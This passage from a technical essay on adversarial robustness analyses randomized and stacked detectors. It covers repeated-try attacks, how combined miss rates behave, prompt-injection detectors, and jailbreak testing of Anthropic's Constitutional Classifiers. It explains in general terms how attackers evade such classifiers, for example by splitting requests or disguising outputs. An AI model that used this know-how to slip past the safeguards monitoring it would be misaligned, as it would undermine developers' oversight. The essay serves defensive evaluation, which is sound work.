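| 0.30 | accept | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | accept | 16% |
| 0.58 | accept | 42% |
| 0.70 | reject | 84% |
| 0.76 | reject | 95% |

An input at 0.30 passes nearly every subset, including those the attacker never tried. The scatter depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible samples, which is why a pollster can estimate an election from a thousand voters. With 9,000 neurons instead of 900, there would be about 10^122 ways to choose 45, but the scatter would be almost the same if the neurons were otherwise similar.

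An input with a score of 0.58 passes the full detector, but 42% of the random subsets reject it because a small upward fluctuation takes it over the threshold. Attacks designed for a fixed detector often produce inputs this close to the threshold. Selective gradient descent, for example, stops lowering the detector score as soon as the input passes. Against random subsets, the attacker should aim well below the threshold, say at 0.30, and check the result on subsets that weren't used in the search. If the attacker can reach 0.30 within the allowed distortion, which depends on the model, the 10^76 subsets add almost no protection. Otherwise, the randomness has made the attack harder.

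The defender could sample fewer neurons to increase the scatter. But the scores of honest inputs would scatter more too, so the defender would have to raise the threshold to keep the same false positive rate, which would let more attacks through.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) describe a more general form of this problem in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They found that most defenses that randomly transform an input before the model processes it have too little randomness to stop even standard PGD, which does not average at each step. This fits the arithmetic above, where an attack that went the wrong way 40% of the time still moved forward. A defense that EOT breaks can therefore also fall to standard PGD, so an attacker should try PGD first because it takes less computation.

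They also identify a trade-off between robustness and invariance, which here means giving the same answer for every random draw. A useful classifier has to recognise an unattacked image of a truck under every random transformation, so designers often train it on transformed images. The better it learns to ignore the transformation, the less the transformation disturbs an attack. A detector that samples neurons has the same problem. It can work with any sample only if different samples give about the same answer, and then an attack that lowers the similarity on some samples will probably lower it on the others.

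In slides on this work, Gao calls stochastic pre-processing "not promising" and suggests using randomness to make the attacker solve separate problems, where a solution to one doesn't work on the others. For example, the model might choose at random between independent parts of an image or between different kinds of data. This would avoid the agreement between draws that makes averaging so effective, but each part or kind of data would have to be enough on its own to classify unattacked inputs.

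### Repeated tries

Randomness can also help the attacker. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that an attacker who fails against a random defense can send the same input again and hope for a better draw. They call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't need a slope or further optimization, only a way to see whether the latest try worked.

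Suppose a detector catches an adversarial input 95% of the time, independently on each try. It catches all of N tries with probability 0.95^N. Within 14 tries, the attacker has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once, and within 50 tries the chance is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The input at 0.76 in the table is caught at roughly this 95% rate. A detector that used all 900 neurons would have rejected it every time.

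Lucas and colleagues compare a random defense with a version of itself that makes one draw and keeps it forever. Let p(x) be the probability that the random defense handles input x correctly on one try, and let q(x) be 1 if the frozen version handles x correctly and 0 if it does not. Then, for N tries,

E[p(x)^N] ≤ E[p(x)] = E[q(x)],

where the averages run over the inputs and, for q, also over which draw the defender happened to freeze. The first step holds because raising a number between 0 and 1 to the power N cannot make it larger. The second holds because a frozen draw is still, at the moment of choosing, an ordinary random draw.

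The paper states the inequality for a single input, as p(x)^N ≤ q(x), but in that form it can be false. If the frozen draw is unlucky for x, q(x) is 0 while p(x)^N may still be positive. Freezing a draw makes some inputs permanently safe and others permanently unsafe, so the comparison is valid only for averages.

For example, suppose a random defense always gets 50 of 100 images right and gets each of the other 50 right 90% of the time. If the attacker tries each image once, the defense gets an average of 95 right. Freezing the random draw keeps that average at 95, however many times the attacker repeats the attempt. If the attacker instead gets ten independent tries per image, the defense gets only about 67 images right on all ten.

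Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tries on randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the classifier and grouped the answers into votes. Even with 100 copies per vote, the number used in the original work, repeated tries reduced the random version's accuracy below that of the version with fixed noise. Nobody had optimized the test images to fool the model, so the errors came from the noise alone.

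*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues instead that a fair test should judge a random defense by its average answer over many draws, since one unlucky draw can make an image look adversarial when the defense usually gets it right. This is sensible for a system that averages over many draws before answering, because its answer hardly changes from one try to the next. A detector that decides on a single draw lacks this stability, so an attacker who needs only one success can benefit from a lucky draw.

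The Nag Factor disappears when repeating an input doesn't produce a new random draw. A system could derive the draw from the input and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same treatment. The attacker could still get a new draw for practically the same image by changing one pixel by one brightness level. Using one draw for every input prevents this but exposes the draw to a white-box attacker.

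Penalties for failed tries also make the attack harder. If the system closes an account after three rejections, the attacker in the earlier example has only a 14% chance of success per account, and the total effort depends on how easily the attacker can open new ones. Repeating a failed input helps only if each try has an independent chance of success. A detector that catches 95% of adversarial inputs may instead always catch the same 95% and never the rest, in which case an input that fails once will fail every time.

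### Three defenses without their randomness

If randomness were the source of a defense's strength, freezing the draw should make the defense much weaker. Lucas and colleagues froze the noise in three published defenses and attacked both versions with PGD on CIFAR-10:

- Randomized smoothing was about equally robust with random and with fixed noise once it used five or more noisy copies per vote.
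- EBM-Def adds noise to an image, then uses a model of typical images to nudge the image back towards something ordinary. The two versions performed almost identically.
- DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. It kept 67% robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) with one noise seed, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% in its original random form. With three seeds it matched the original.

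Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from voting and denoising, which work without fresh randomness. The first two results support this well. DiffPure's loss of 21 percentage points with a single seed fits less well, and its recovery with a second seed is suspicious because an attacker who knows that the system alternates between two noise patterns can average over both, so the second should add little security. Most likely the alternation interfered with the attack, which came from AutoAttack, and both the 83% and the 88% were too high.

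Later attacks on DiffPure support this reading. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) measured 81.45% robust accuracy against BPDA on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but 46.84% against an attack that used gradients through the whole denoising process. It also found that PGD with EOT succeeds more often than AutoAttack against defenses of this type.

Much of the difficulty in attacking diffusion defenses had little to do with randomness. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons why AutoAttack fails on them: slopes that shrink to nothing or explode over the many denoising steps, the memory needed to compute those slopes, and the large amount of randomness. It deals with the memory problem by computing the slope one segment at a time. According to *ADBM* (2024), DiffPure's designers combined EOT with an approximate slope that later researchers judged flawed, and the improved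 attacks of 2023 were still insufficient. *ADBM* recommends using enough steps and enough random samples.

DiffPure keeps some robustness, since 46.84% is far above the 0% of an undefended model. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes part of this robustness to randomness. It argues that EOT against such a defense works like a transfer attack, the substitute-model method that black-box attackers use. Averaging over random draws makes the slope less noisy while the attacker searches for an input, but the system still makes a new draw when that input arrives. The averaged slope was only slightly more similar to the slope on a new draw than the slopes on two separate draws were to each other.

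Some of that low similarity is expected, because even a perfect average will not closely resemble a single draw's slope when most of that slope is noise. The attacker also needs an input that works on most draws rather than a match with any one of them. Still, the finding shows that ten or twenty draws may be too few for a defense with this much randomness. DiffPure is therefore the best evidence so far that large amounts of randomness can make a white-box attack harder, though its high early scores owed much to weak attacks.

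### Where randomness does help

The case for added randomness is strongest against black-box attackers, who often decide how to change an input by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs. Random noise can hide the difference between those outputs. If the noise is ten times as large as the difference, the attacker has to repeat each query about 100 times to average the noise down to the same size. An attack that needs 41,000 queries on a fixed system would then need about four million, which is expensive and easy to notice. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness makes query attacks harder, and Gao also accepts this in the slides. An operator who hides the model and limits queries may therefore gain something from randomness that a white-box test would not show. The operator still has to limit repeated tries, because the Nag Factor also works without access to the model.

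Sharad, Truong and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018). Their defense, randomized squeezing, adds a random amount between −δ and δ to every pixel and then simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colour levels. They first tested it against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defense. On CIFAR-10, with colours reduced to 5 bits, accuracy under eleven attacks rose from about 21% without the noise to 49% with it. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from about 95% to 85%.

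The noise helped most where the original defense was weak. On ImageNet, adding noise to the 5-bit reduction raised accuracy under attack from about 31% to 68%, but noise alone, without squeezing, also reached about 68%. Median smoothing (replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours) already gave 68%, and adding noise lowered this to 66% and reduced accuracy on unattacked images by eight percentage points.

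White-box attackers using BPDA and EOT still succeeded, but they needed more steps and larger distortions. Against the versions without randomness, fewer than 20 steps gave the attacker's chosen label a probability of 0.8. Against randomized squeezing, the attack needed about 45 steps to reach even 0.6 at the lower noise level, and about 140 at the higher one. The overall change to the image needed for a confident wrong answer rose from below 0.02 without randomness to above 0.025 and 0.035 at the two noise levels.

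Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be enough when an attacker has little time or must keep the change very small. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject the argument about time, arguing that a defense is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. They are clearly right about attackers who can prepare inputs in advance, and 140 steps take very little computation. The extra distortion matters more, since it can determine whether an attack succeeds when the allowed distortion is fixed.

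Sharad and colleagues also allow the attacker only one submission per original image, so that nobody gets credit for slightly changed copies of one successful input. But this rule also excludes the repeated tries that Lucas and colleagues studied.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven defenses against printed patterns that hide a person from a camera system. They found that defenses with complex or stochastic models were relatively robust to adaptive attacks. Under these attacks, the performance of DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, fell less than that of NutNet, which also relies on a generative model.

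DIFFender started much lower, though. Against ordinary patches, its average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the system found people, was 56.23, compared with 76.53 for NutNet and 30.74 with no defense. Zheng and colleagues attribute its resilience to randomness that "complicates the training of adaptive attacks". Gradient masking would produce the same apparent resilience, and DiffPure's early scores show how misleading that can be. The result would be more convincing if DIFFender also held up against an attack that averaged over many random draws and followed the gradient through the whole diffusion process.

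Randomized smoothing offers a proof, which none of these experiments can. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the noisy copies of the altered image look much like those of the original, so the vote cannot shift far. In the best-known version, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading label would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, no change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. For pixel values between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this limit is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

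The proof concerns the average over all possible noise, which the system estimates from random copies, so it doesn't depend on hiding the draws from the attacker during the search. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that if the defender fixes the noise and the attacker knows it, the estimate is no longer valid and the certificate is lost. In their tests, though, PGD did no better against the fixed noise. The certificate also covers only changes below the stated size. Sharad and colleagues cite an attack that makes larger changes, which people still don't notice, and causes the system to certify the wrong label.

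## What additional detectors and layers do to an attacker

Authors can also keep a broken detector and add others beside it. The usual rule for combining them is a veto, so the system rejects an input if any one check rejects it. If check j gives input x the score g_j(x) and has the threshold t_j, the system accepts x only when

g_j(x) ≤ t_j for every j, or equivalently max_j (g_j(x) − t_j) ≤ 0.

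Each check accepts some region of the input space. The attacker needs an input that fools the classifier and lies where all these regions overlap. Adding a check never makes this easier, as long as the old thresholds stay where they are, but how much harder it gets depends on the overlap. Suppose the smallest change that fools the classifier and passes detector A has size 1.0, and the smallest that fools it and passes detector B has size 1.2. Any input that passes both also passes B, so the attacker now needs a change of at least 1.2. That is enough if the smallest change that passes B also passes A. Otherwise the attacker may need a larger change, perhaps 3.0. If no change within the distortion bound fools the classifier and passes both detectors, the defense works.

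The rule with the maximum shows that a stack of detectors is mathematically a single detector with a more complicated score, so attacks on single detectors can be applied to stacks too. In selective gradient descent, for example, the detector steps can lower the score of whichever check is furthest over its threshold. The honeypot amendment that planted several trapdoors per label was a stack of this kind, because an input had to be unlike every signature to pass.

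### When miss rates multiply

Stacking looks attractive because small miss rates multiply into tiny ones. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks that see the same inputs. With miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that gets past both is

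p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, both miss the same attack 1% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0, and 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the figure is 10%, because the second detector catches nothing that the first one misses.

Even if two detectors' misses have a correlation of 0, adding the second detector protects only against attackers who don't adapt. Suppose that out of 10,000 adversarial inputs, detector A misses 1,000, detector B misses 1,000, and both miss 100, or 1%. An attacker who can compute both scores has no reason to send anything except those 100 inputs, and both detectors miss all of them.

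The multiplication does matter for attackers who cannot see the scores and have to guess. If they draw from this collection at random, they need about 100 tries per success instead of 10. An attacker who follows a slope towards the overlap avoids most of those extra tries.

### The price in false alarms

Honest inputs also have to pass every check. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of honest inputs, and their errors are independent, the system rejects 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of honest inputs. Comparing this stack with a single detector at 5% favors the stack, because the single detector would also catch more attacks if it could reject 14.3% of honest inputs. A fair comparison keeps the combined rate at 5%, so each of the three checks can wrongly reject only about 1.7% of honest inputs.

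Suppose a detector catches 90% of a fixed set of attacks at a 5% false positive rate and 80% at 1.7%. Three such detectors, each set to 1.7% to keep their combined false positive rate at about 5% or less, would together miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the attacks if their misses were independent. A single detector set to 5% misses 10%. If all three miss the same attacks, the three together miss 20%, twice as many as the single detector.

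False alarms can overlap too, which helps the defender. If three detectors each reject the same 5% of honest inputs, together they still reject only 5%. The worst detectors to combine are therefore those that miss the same attacks but reject different honest inputs.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often seven safeguards around a language model led to refusals of harmless requests. On a set of 100, the most restrictive safeguard led to 39 refusals when used alone. Tested one at a time, the seven refused 60 different requests in total, fewer than the 81 expected if their errors were independent. But all seven together refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The combined system also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests.

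The extra refusals arose because some of these safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its answer, which affects what the other safeguards receive. The veto rule describes checks that read an input without changing it. Once a layer modifies the input, the separate false positive rates no longer determine the combined rate.

### Three combined defenses from 2017

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each defense. They took 100 random test images, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and searched for small changes to the rest that fooled the classifier and passed the checks. They measured distortion as the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

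Feature squeezing, a defense by Xu and colleagues, simplifies an image in two ways. Reducing the number of color levels removes small changes to many pixels, and median smoothing removes large changes to a few. The detector runs the classifier on the original image and both simplified versions, then compares the three lists of label probabilities. If the classifier gives "truck" 90% and "frog" 10% on the original, but 60% and 40% on a simplified version, the lists differ by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The detector rejects an image when the largest such difference exceeds a threshold, which was 0.3076 for MNIST. Against attacks not designed to evade it, the detector was right 99.74% of the time.

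The next defense, by Abbasi and Gagné, is an ensemble of specialists. For each of the ten digits in MNIST, it trains one classifier on the labels that attacks most often confuse with that digit and another on the remaining labels. It adds a generalist trained on all ten digits, for 21 classifiers in total. If the generalist and every specialist that can output a label agree on it, the system averages their confidence. Otherwise it averages all 21, which gives a low confidence, so the system can reject the image. The attack summed the losses of every classifier that could output the target label and optimized the total. An attack image counted as a success only if its confidence was higher than that of the average unmodified image.

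The designers of both these defenses meant their parts to work together. For the last defense, He, Wei and colleagues combined three unrelated detectors themselves. Gong's detector is a classifier trained to separate original images from adversarial ones. Metzen's does the same with activations from inside the network, and Feinman's estimates how unusual the last hidden layer's activations are. The attack treated "adversarial" as an eleventh label, which the system assigns whenever the highest of the three detector scores passes the threshold. The attacker then only had to reach any other wrong label.

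The average distortions were as follows. The networks differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Defense | Dataset | Without the defense | Parts alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 (colour), 1.57 (smoothing) | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 (colour), 0.205 (smoothing) | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 3.65 | not given | 3.87 |
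| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

The attacks on combined feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded for every image. On MNIST, fooling the combined squeezing detector took 23% more distortion than colour reduction alone, and fooling the 21 specialists and generalist took 6% more than a single classifier. When the target was a digit that classifiers under attack commonly confuse with the original, attacks on the specialists needed an average distortion of only 3.06, although the specialists were designed around those confusions.

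On CIFAR-10, the attack on the combined feature-squeezing defense needed less distortion (0.601) than the attack on one of its parts, colour reduction (0.945), most likely because the search against colour reduction was poor. An image that passes the combined detector gets similar probabilities with and without colour reduction, so if it fools the classifier without colour reduction, it almost always fools it with colour reduction too. Nearly every success against the combination is therefore also a success against colour reduction, and the true minimum for colour reduction alone can hardly be above 0.601. Rounding colours leaves no slope for the search to follow, so the attack on that part relied on random restarts and on checking images along the way. These distortions are upper limits on what an attacker needs, and a better search can lower them.

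He, Wei and colleagues describe all the distortions as small. This is fair for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.601 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by less than three brightness levels out of 255. On MNIST, 4.76 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by about 43 levels, which is easy to notice. Attacking feature squeezing on MNIST did require more than three times the distortion needed for an undefended model, but colour reduction accounted for most of the increase.

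For the three detectors, distortion rose by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. He, Wei and colleagues say that the stack needed only slightly more distortion than its strongest detector, but they give no separate figures for each detector. They kept each detector's own threshold, so the stack must have rejected at least as many clean images as any single detector. This gave the defense an advantage in the comparison, but the changes to the images were still too small to see.

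To explain the weak result, they built adversarial images against one detector at a time and tried them on the others. Images made to fool Gong's detector also fooled Metzen's in 43% of cases, and images made for Metzen's fooled Gong's in 51%. Both sets fooled Feinman's more than 90% of the time. Images made for Feinman's detector, the weakest, fooled each of the other two only about a fifth of the time. An attacker who targeted only some of the detectors would therefore have had a fair chance of getting past all three, and one who targeted all three together needed little extra distortion to do so.

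### Detectors that fail together

Newer detectors also fail on attacks built for other detectors. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) proposes a detector for printed patches that hide people from a camera system. Older detectors use a fixed threshold to pick out strongly active neurons or unusually complex image regions, and an attacker can learn to stay under it. SpaNN applies 20 thresholds to the activity in the network's first layer and examines how the clusters of active neurons change from one threshold to the next.

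To test it, they optimized patches for a weighted sum,

(1 − γ) · L + γ · s,

where L is low when the patch hides people, s is SpaNN's detection score, and γ sets how much evasion counts. They made five patches at each of seven values of γ. The patches that evaded SpaNN also lowered the detection rates of three older detectors, Jedi, Themis and ObjectSeeker, which the attack had not used at all. For Jedi and Themis, the drop went well beyond what their own designers had found with attacks aimed at them. NAPGuard, a network trained to recognise patches, was unaffected at most settings but fell sharply, and further than SpaNN, when γ reached 0.95.

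Evasion may not explain all of this drop. As γ rose, the patches became much worse at hiding people. Jedi, Themis and ObjectSeeker raise an alarm when covering part of the image changes what the model finds in it, so they tend to miss a patch that has no effect. Byrd Victorica and colleagues make this point about ObjectSeeker, and the same reasoning applies to the other two. NAPGuard looks for the patch itself, so its failure at the highest setting is the clearest sign of a weakness shared with SpaNN. The patches' loss of effectiveness is also a setback for the attacker, but SpaNN alone was enough to cause it.

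Detectors of AI-generated images show the same pattern without that complication. *RAID* (2025) contains images altered to fool seven such detectors at once. At a distortion bound of 16/255, twice the usual one, these images fooled detectors outside the group between 20.0% and 81.1% of the time. In separate tests, images altered to fool six of the seven transferred strongly to the seventh, whatever its architecture.

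A defender who adds a detector similar to the existing ones may therefore gain much less than its own detection rate suggests. An attack designed to evade the existing detectors can already go some way toward evading the new one, while honest users still face its false alarms. A simple check before adding a detector is to attack the existing system and count how many of the successful inputs the new detector catches. If it catches few, it isn't worth adding, but catching many is inconclusive because an attacker can target all the detectors together. Images made to evade Feinman's detector rarely got past the other two, yet a joint attack defeated all three.

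### Checks that rest on different signals

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) argues for combining checks that work in unrelated ways to detect prompt injection, in which text hidden in an email or a web page gives a language model instructions that its operator never intended. One check compares wording with known attacks, using a method biologists developed to align genetic sequences. Another looks for an abrupt change of writing style within a document. Munirathinam claims that evading several such checks at once is "strictly harder" than evading a stronger version of one.

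The veto rule doesn't guarantee that an added check makes the attack harder. The check must reject the inputs that evade the other checks with the least distortion, and it can work in an entirely new way without doing so. The detectors of Gong, Metzen and Feinman examine pixels, inner activations and the density of final-layer activations, respectively, yet an attacker needed only 60% more distortion to evade all three.

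Munirathinam reports adaptive attacks, but each targets a single check. When the attacker chose synonyms that the alignment check did not cover, its detections fell from 19 of 20 to none. The style check skips short texts, so shortening the attacks reduced its detections from 20 of 20 to none. The full system still caught all 20 of the shortened attacks, and it caught 14 with its trained classifier switched off. Munirathinam offers this as partial support for combining different signals.

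However, those 20 attacks were adapted only to the style check. Nobody had altered them to evade the classifier, which caught all 20, or applied the synonym trick that had already defeated the alignment check, which caught eight. The test shows that the remaining checks can catch inputs designed to evade a different check, which is useful against a careless attacker. It doesn't show whether it is hard to evade all the checks at once, and Munirathinam leaves the attack on every layer to a later version.

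A further test, without adaptive attacks, used 50 artificial business documents, 30 of which contained instructions written to blend in. With the classifier turned off, the combined system caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. The style check alone caught none and also wrongly flagged 2, so it probably added only false alarms on these documents.

Better evidence for complementary signals comes from images. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector with two scores, RT and LT, that look for inconsistencies between a network's layers. The paper tests it with an orthogonal attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, holding the false positive rate at 5%. The system handled 33.7% of the attacked images correctly with both scores, and about 17% with either one removed. The comparison is fair because the attack targeted every score in use and the two-score detector was allowed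 no extra false alarms.

The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the orthogonal attack was not the strongest one available. At a 50% false positive rate, the system stopped 80.8% of orthogonal attacks but only 68.5% of ordinary PGD attacks aimed at the combined score. The 33.7% figure is therefore probably too high as well, and even if it is accurate, about two thirds of the attacks succeeded.

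Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards that work in different ways, including filters on wording, probes that read the model's activations, a vote over altered copies of the prompt, and a guard model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. Against Vicuna-7B, an openly available model with weak safety training, an adaptive attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, and all seven together reduced it to 2.3%, a difference too small to measure in 300 attempts. The other six together reduced it to 57%, and the best of those six alone reduced it to 65%.

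When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 adversarial prompts through each of the seven safeguards in this stack, four let nearly all of them through and left the model's answers unchanged. The one strong safeguard, the guard model, was less dependable than it first appeared. A different kind of attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried to predict the result for the six weaker safeguards combined from separate attacks on each one. They counted a request as vulnerable only if all six attacks had succeeded on it. This gave 47%, ten points below the measured 57%, so the separate tests made the stack look safer than it was. They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance could explain much of it, because the attack is random and its results vary between runs. Two runs against the unprotected model, each with a 74% success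 rate and a correlation of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on only 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%, of requests. That is seven points below the 74% success rate, even with no layers present. The gaps for pairs of safeguards were similar, at seven to nine points.

In *STACK*, a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a layered system inspired by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what enters and leaves a language model. The system held off the best existing attack they tried on a set of clearly harmful requests, but failed 71% of the time against an attack designed for layered systems.

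## Extra layers in a deployed system: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *STACK*, McKenzie and colleagues attacked an imitation of Constitutional Classifiers, the layered system that guards the Claude language models sold by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic has rebuilt the original since attackers first got through it. The classifiers act as the detector, and the attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Most of the people who attacked Anthropic's system worked by hand, without access to the model's parameters, and Anthropic paid them for successes.

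### The 2025 design

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output classifier doesn't see the prompt. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

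Both classifiers learn from artificial examples. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model with no safety training then writes prompts and answers for every category on the list. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses another model to invent new attacks. This design makes amendments fairly easy, because if somebody finds a gap, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and train again.

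The first big test was a bounty program on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

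That prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. A later version used smaller classifiers and new thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed by 23.7%, and it cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The drop in jailbreak success is weaker evidence than the bounty result, because the prompts were fixed, whereas bounty participants could adapt theirs.

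Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty prompts with parts of the defense removed. With only the model's own safety training in place, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The participants had written these prompts against both classifiers together, so the replay doesn't measure how well someone could do against one classifier alone.

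### What attackers found afterwards

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week attacking a model guarded by its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the method, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo gave participants automatic feedback on their answers, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

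Government testers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found more weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that one of these discoveries led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that exploit.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, sort the remaining weaknesses into two groups. Attackers could break up a request to get it past the input classifier, or have the model disguise its answer to get it past the output classifier. Such attacks also made the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better attack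 could reduce the quality of the answers less.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

The first part of the 2026 amendment replaces the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It processes the prompt, then the answer as the model generates it, and evaluates each piece of the answer together with the prompt.

Two separate classifiers accept an exchange when the prompt passes one test and the answer passes the other. If they accept prompt A with answer A, and prompt B with answer B, they must also accept prompt A with answer B, whatever that pair means, because each half has already passed. Training cannot remove this limit, and adjusting the thresholds only changes which halves pass. A classifier that reads both halves together should do better because it can reject that pair and still accept each half in other pairs. Unlike the stacks of detectors discussed earlier, this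 amendment gives a single check more information.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier already worked as an exchange classifier, so they didn't need to train a special one. In human testing, serious vulnerabilities per query fell by about half. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, since a larger model now had to process the answers as well as the prompts.

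### A cascade to save computation

The second part is a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier that uses three times as much compute. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for using the large classifier on every exchange. The small classifier accounts for 1/1.3, or 77%, of the total, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

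Overall, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from a newer model in the second stage, which used a third of its predecessor's compute when run alone. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about two.

A cascade catches no more attacks than its second stage would alone. Unlike the veto described in the previous section, it refuses only if both stages flag an attack, so an attacker needs to get past only one of them. If the first stage misses 1% of some set of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the cascade misses 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%, which is slightly worse than the second stage alone. Designers keep this loss small by making the first stage very sensitive, which is practical because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than directly to a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues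 set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

### A probe on the model's activations

The third part makes the first stage almost free. While Claude writes, it computes a long list of activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up, which gives one score per token:

z_t = W · a_t + b,

where a_t is the list of activations at token t, and W and b are what the probe learns. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

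Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may start with perfectly innocent text, and ordinary training would punish the probe for giving that text a low score. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger a refusal. They then weight the training error at each position by

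w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s),

where z̄_t is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 2, the weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. The innocent opening hardly counts. A high score in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, since a single alarm can stop the answer.

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger exchange classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In the units used above, compute falls from 1.3 to about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the guarded model, here Claude Opus 4.

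The probe also seems to improve detection. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, it did almost as well as the larger classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. However, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the combination on the same exchanges they used to score it, and the attacks were already written, so the result is little evidence of how well the pair would detect someone trying to evade both.

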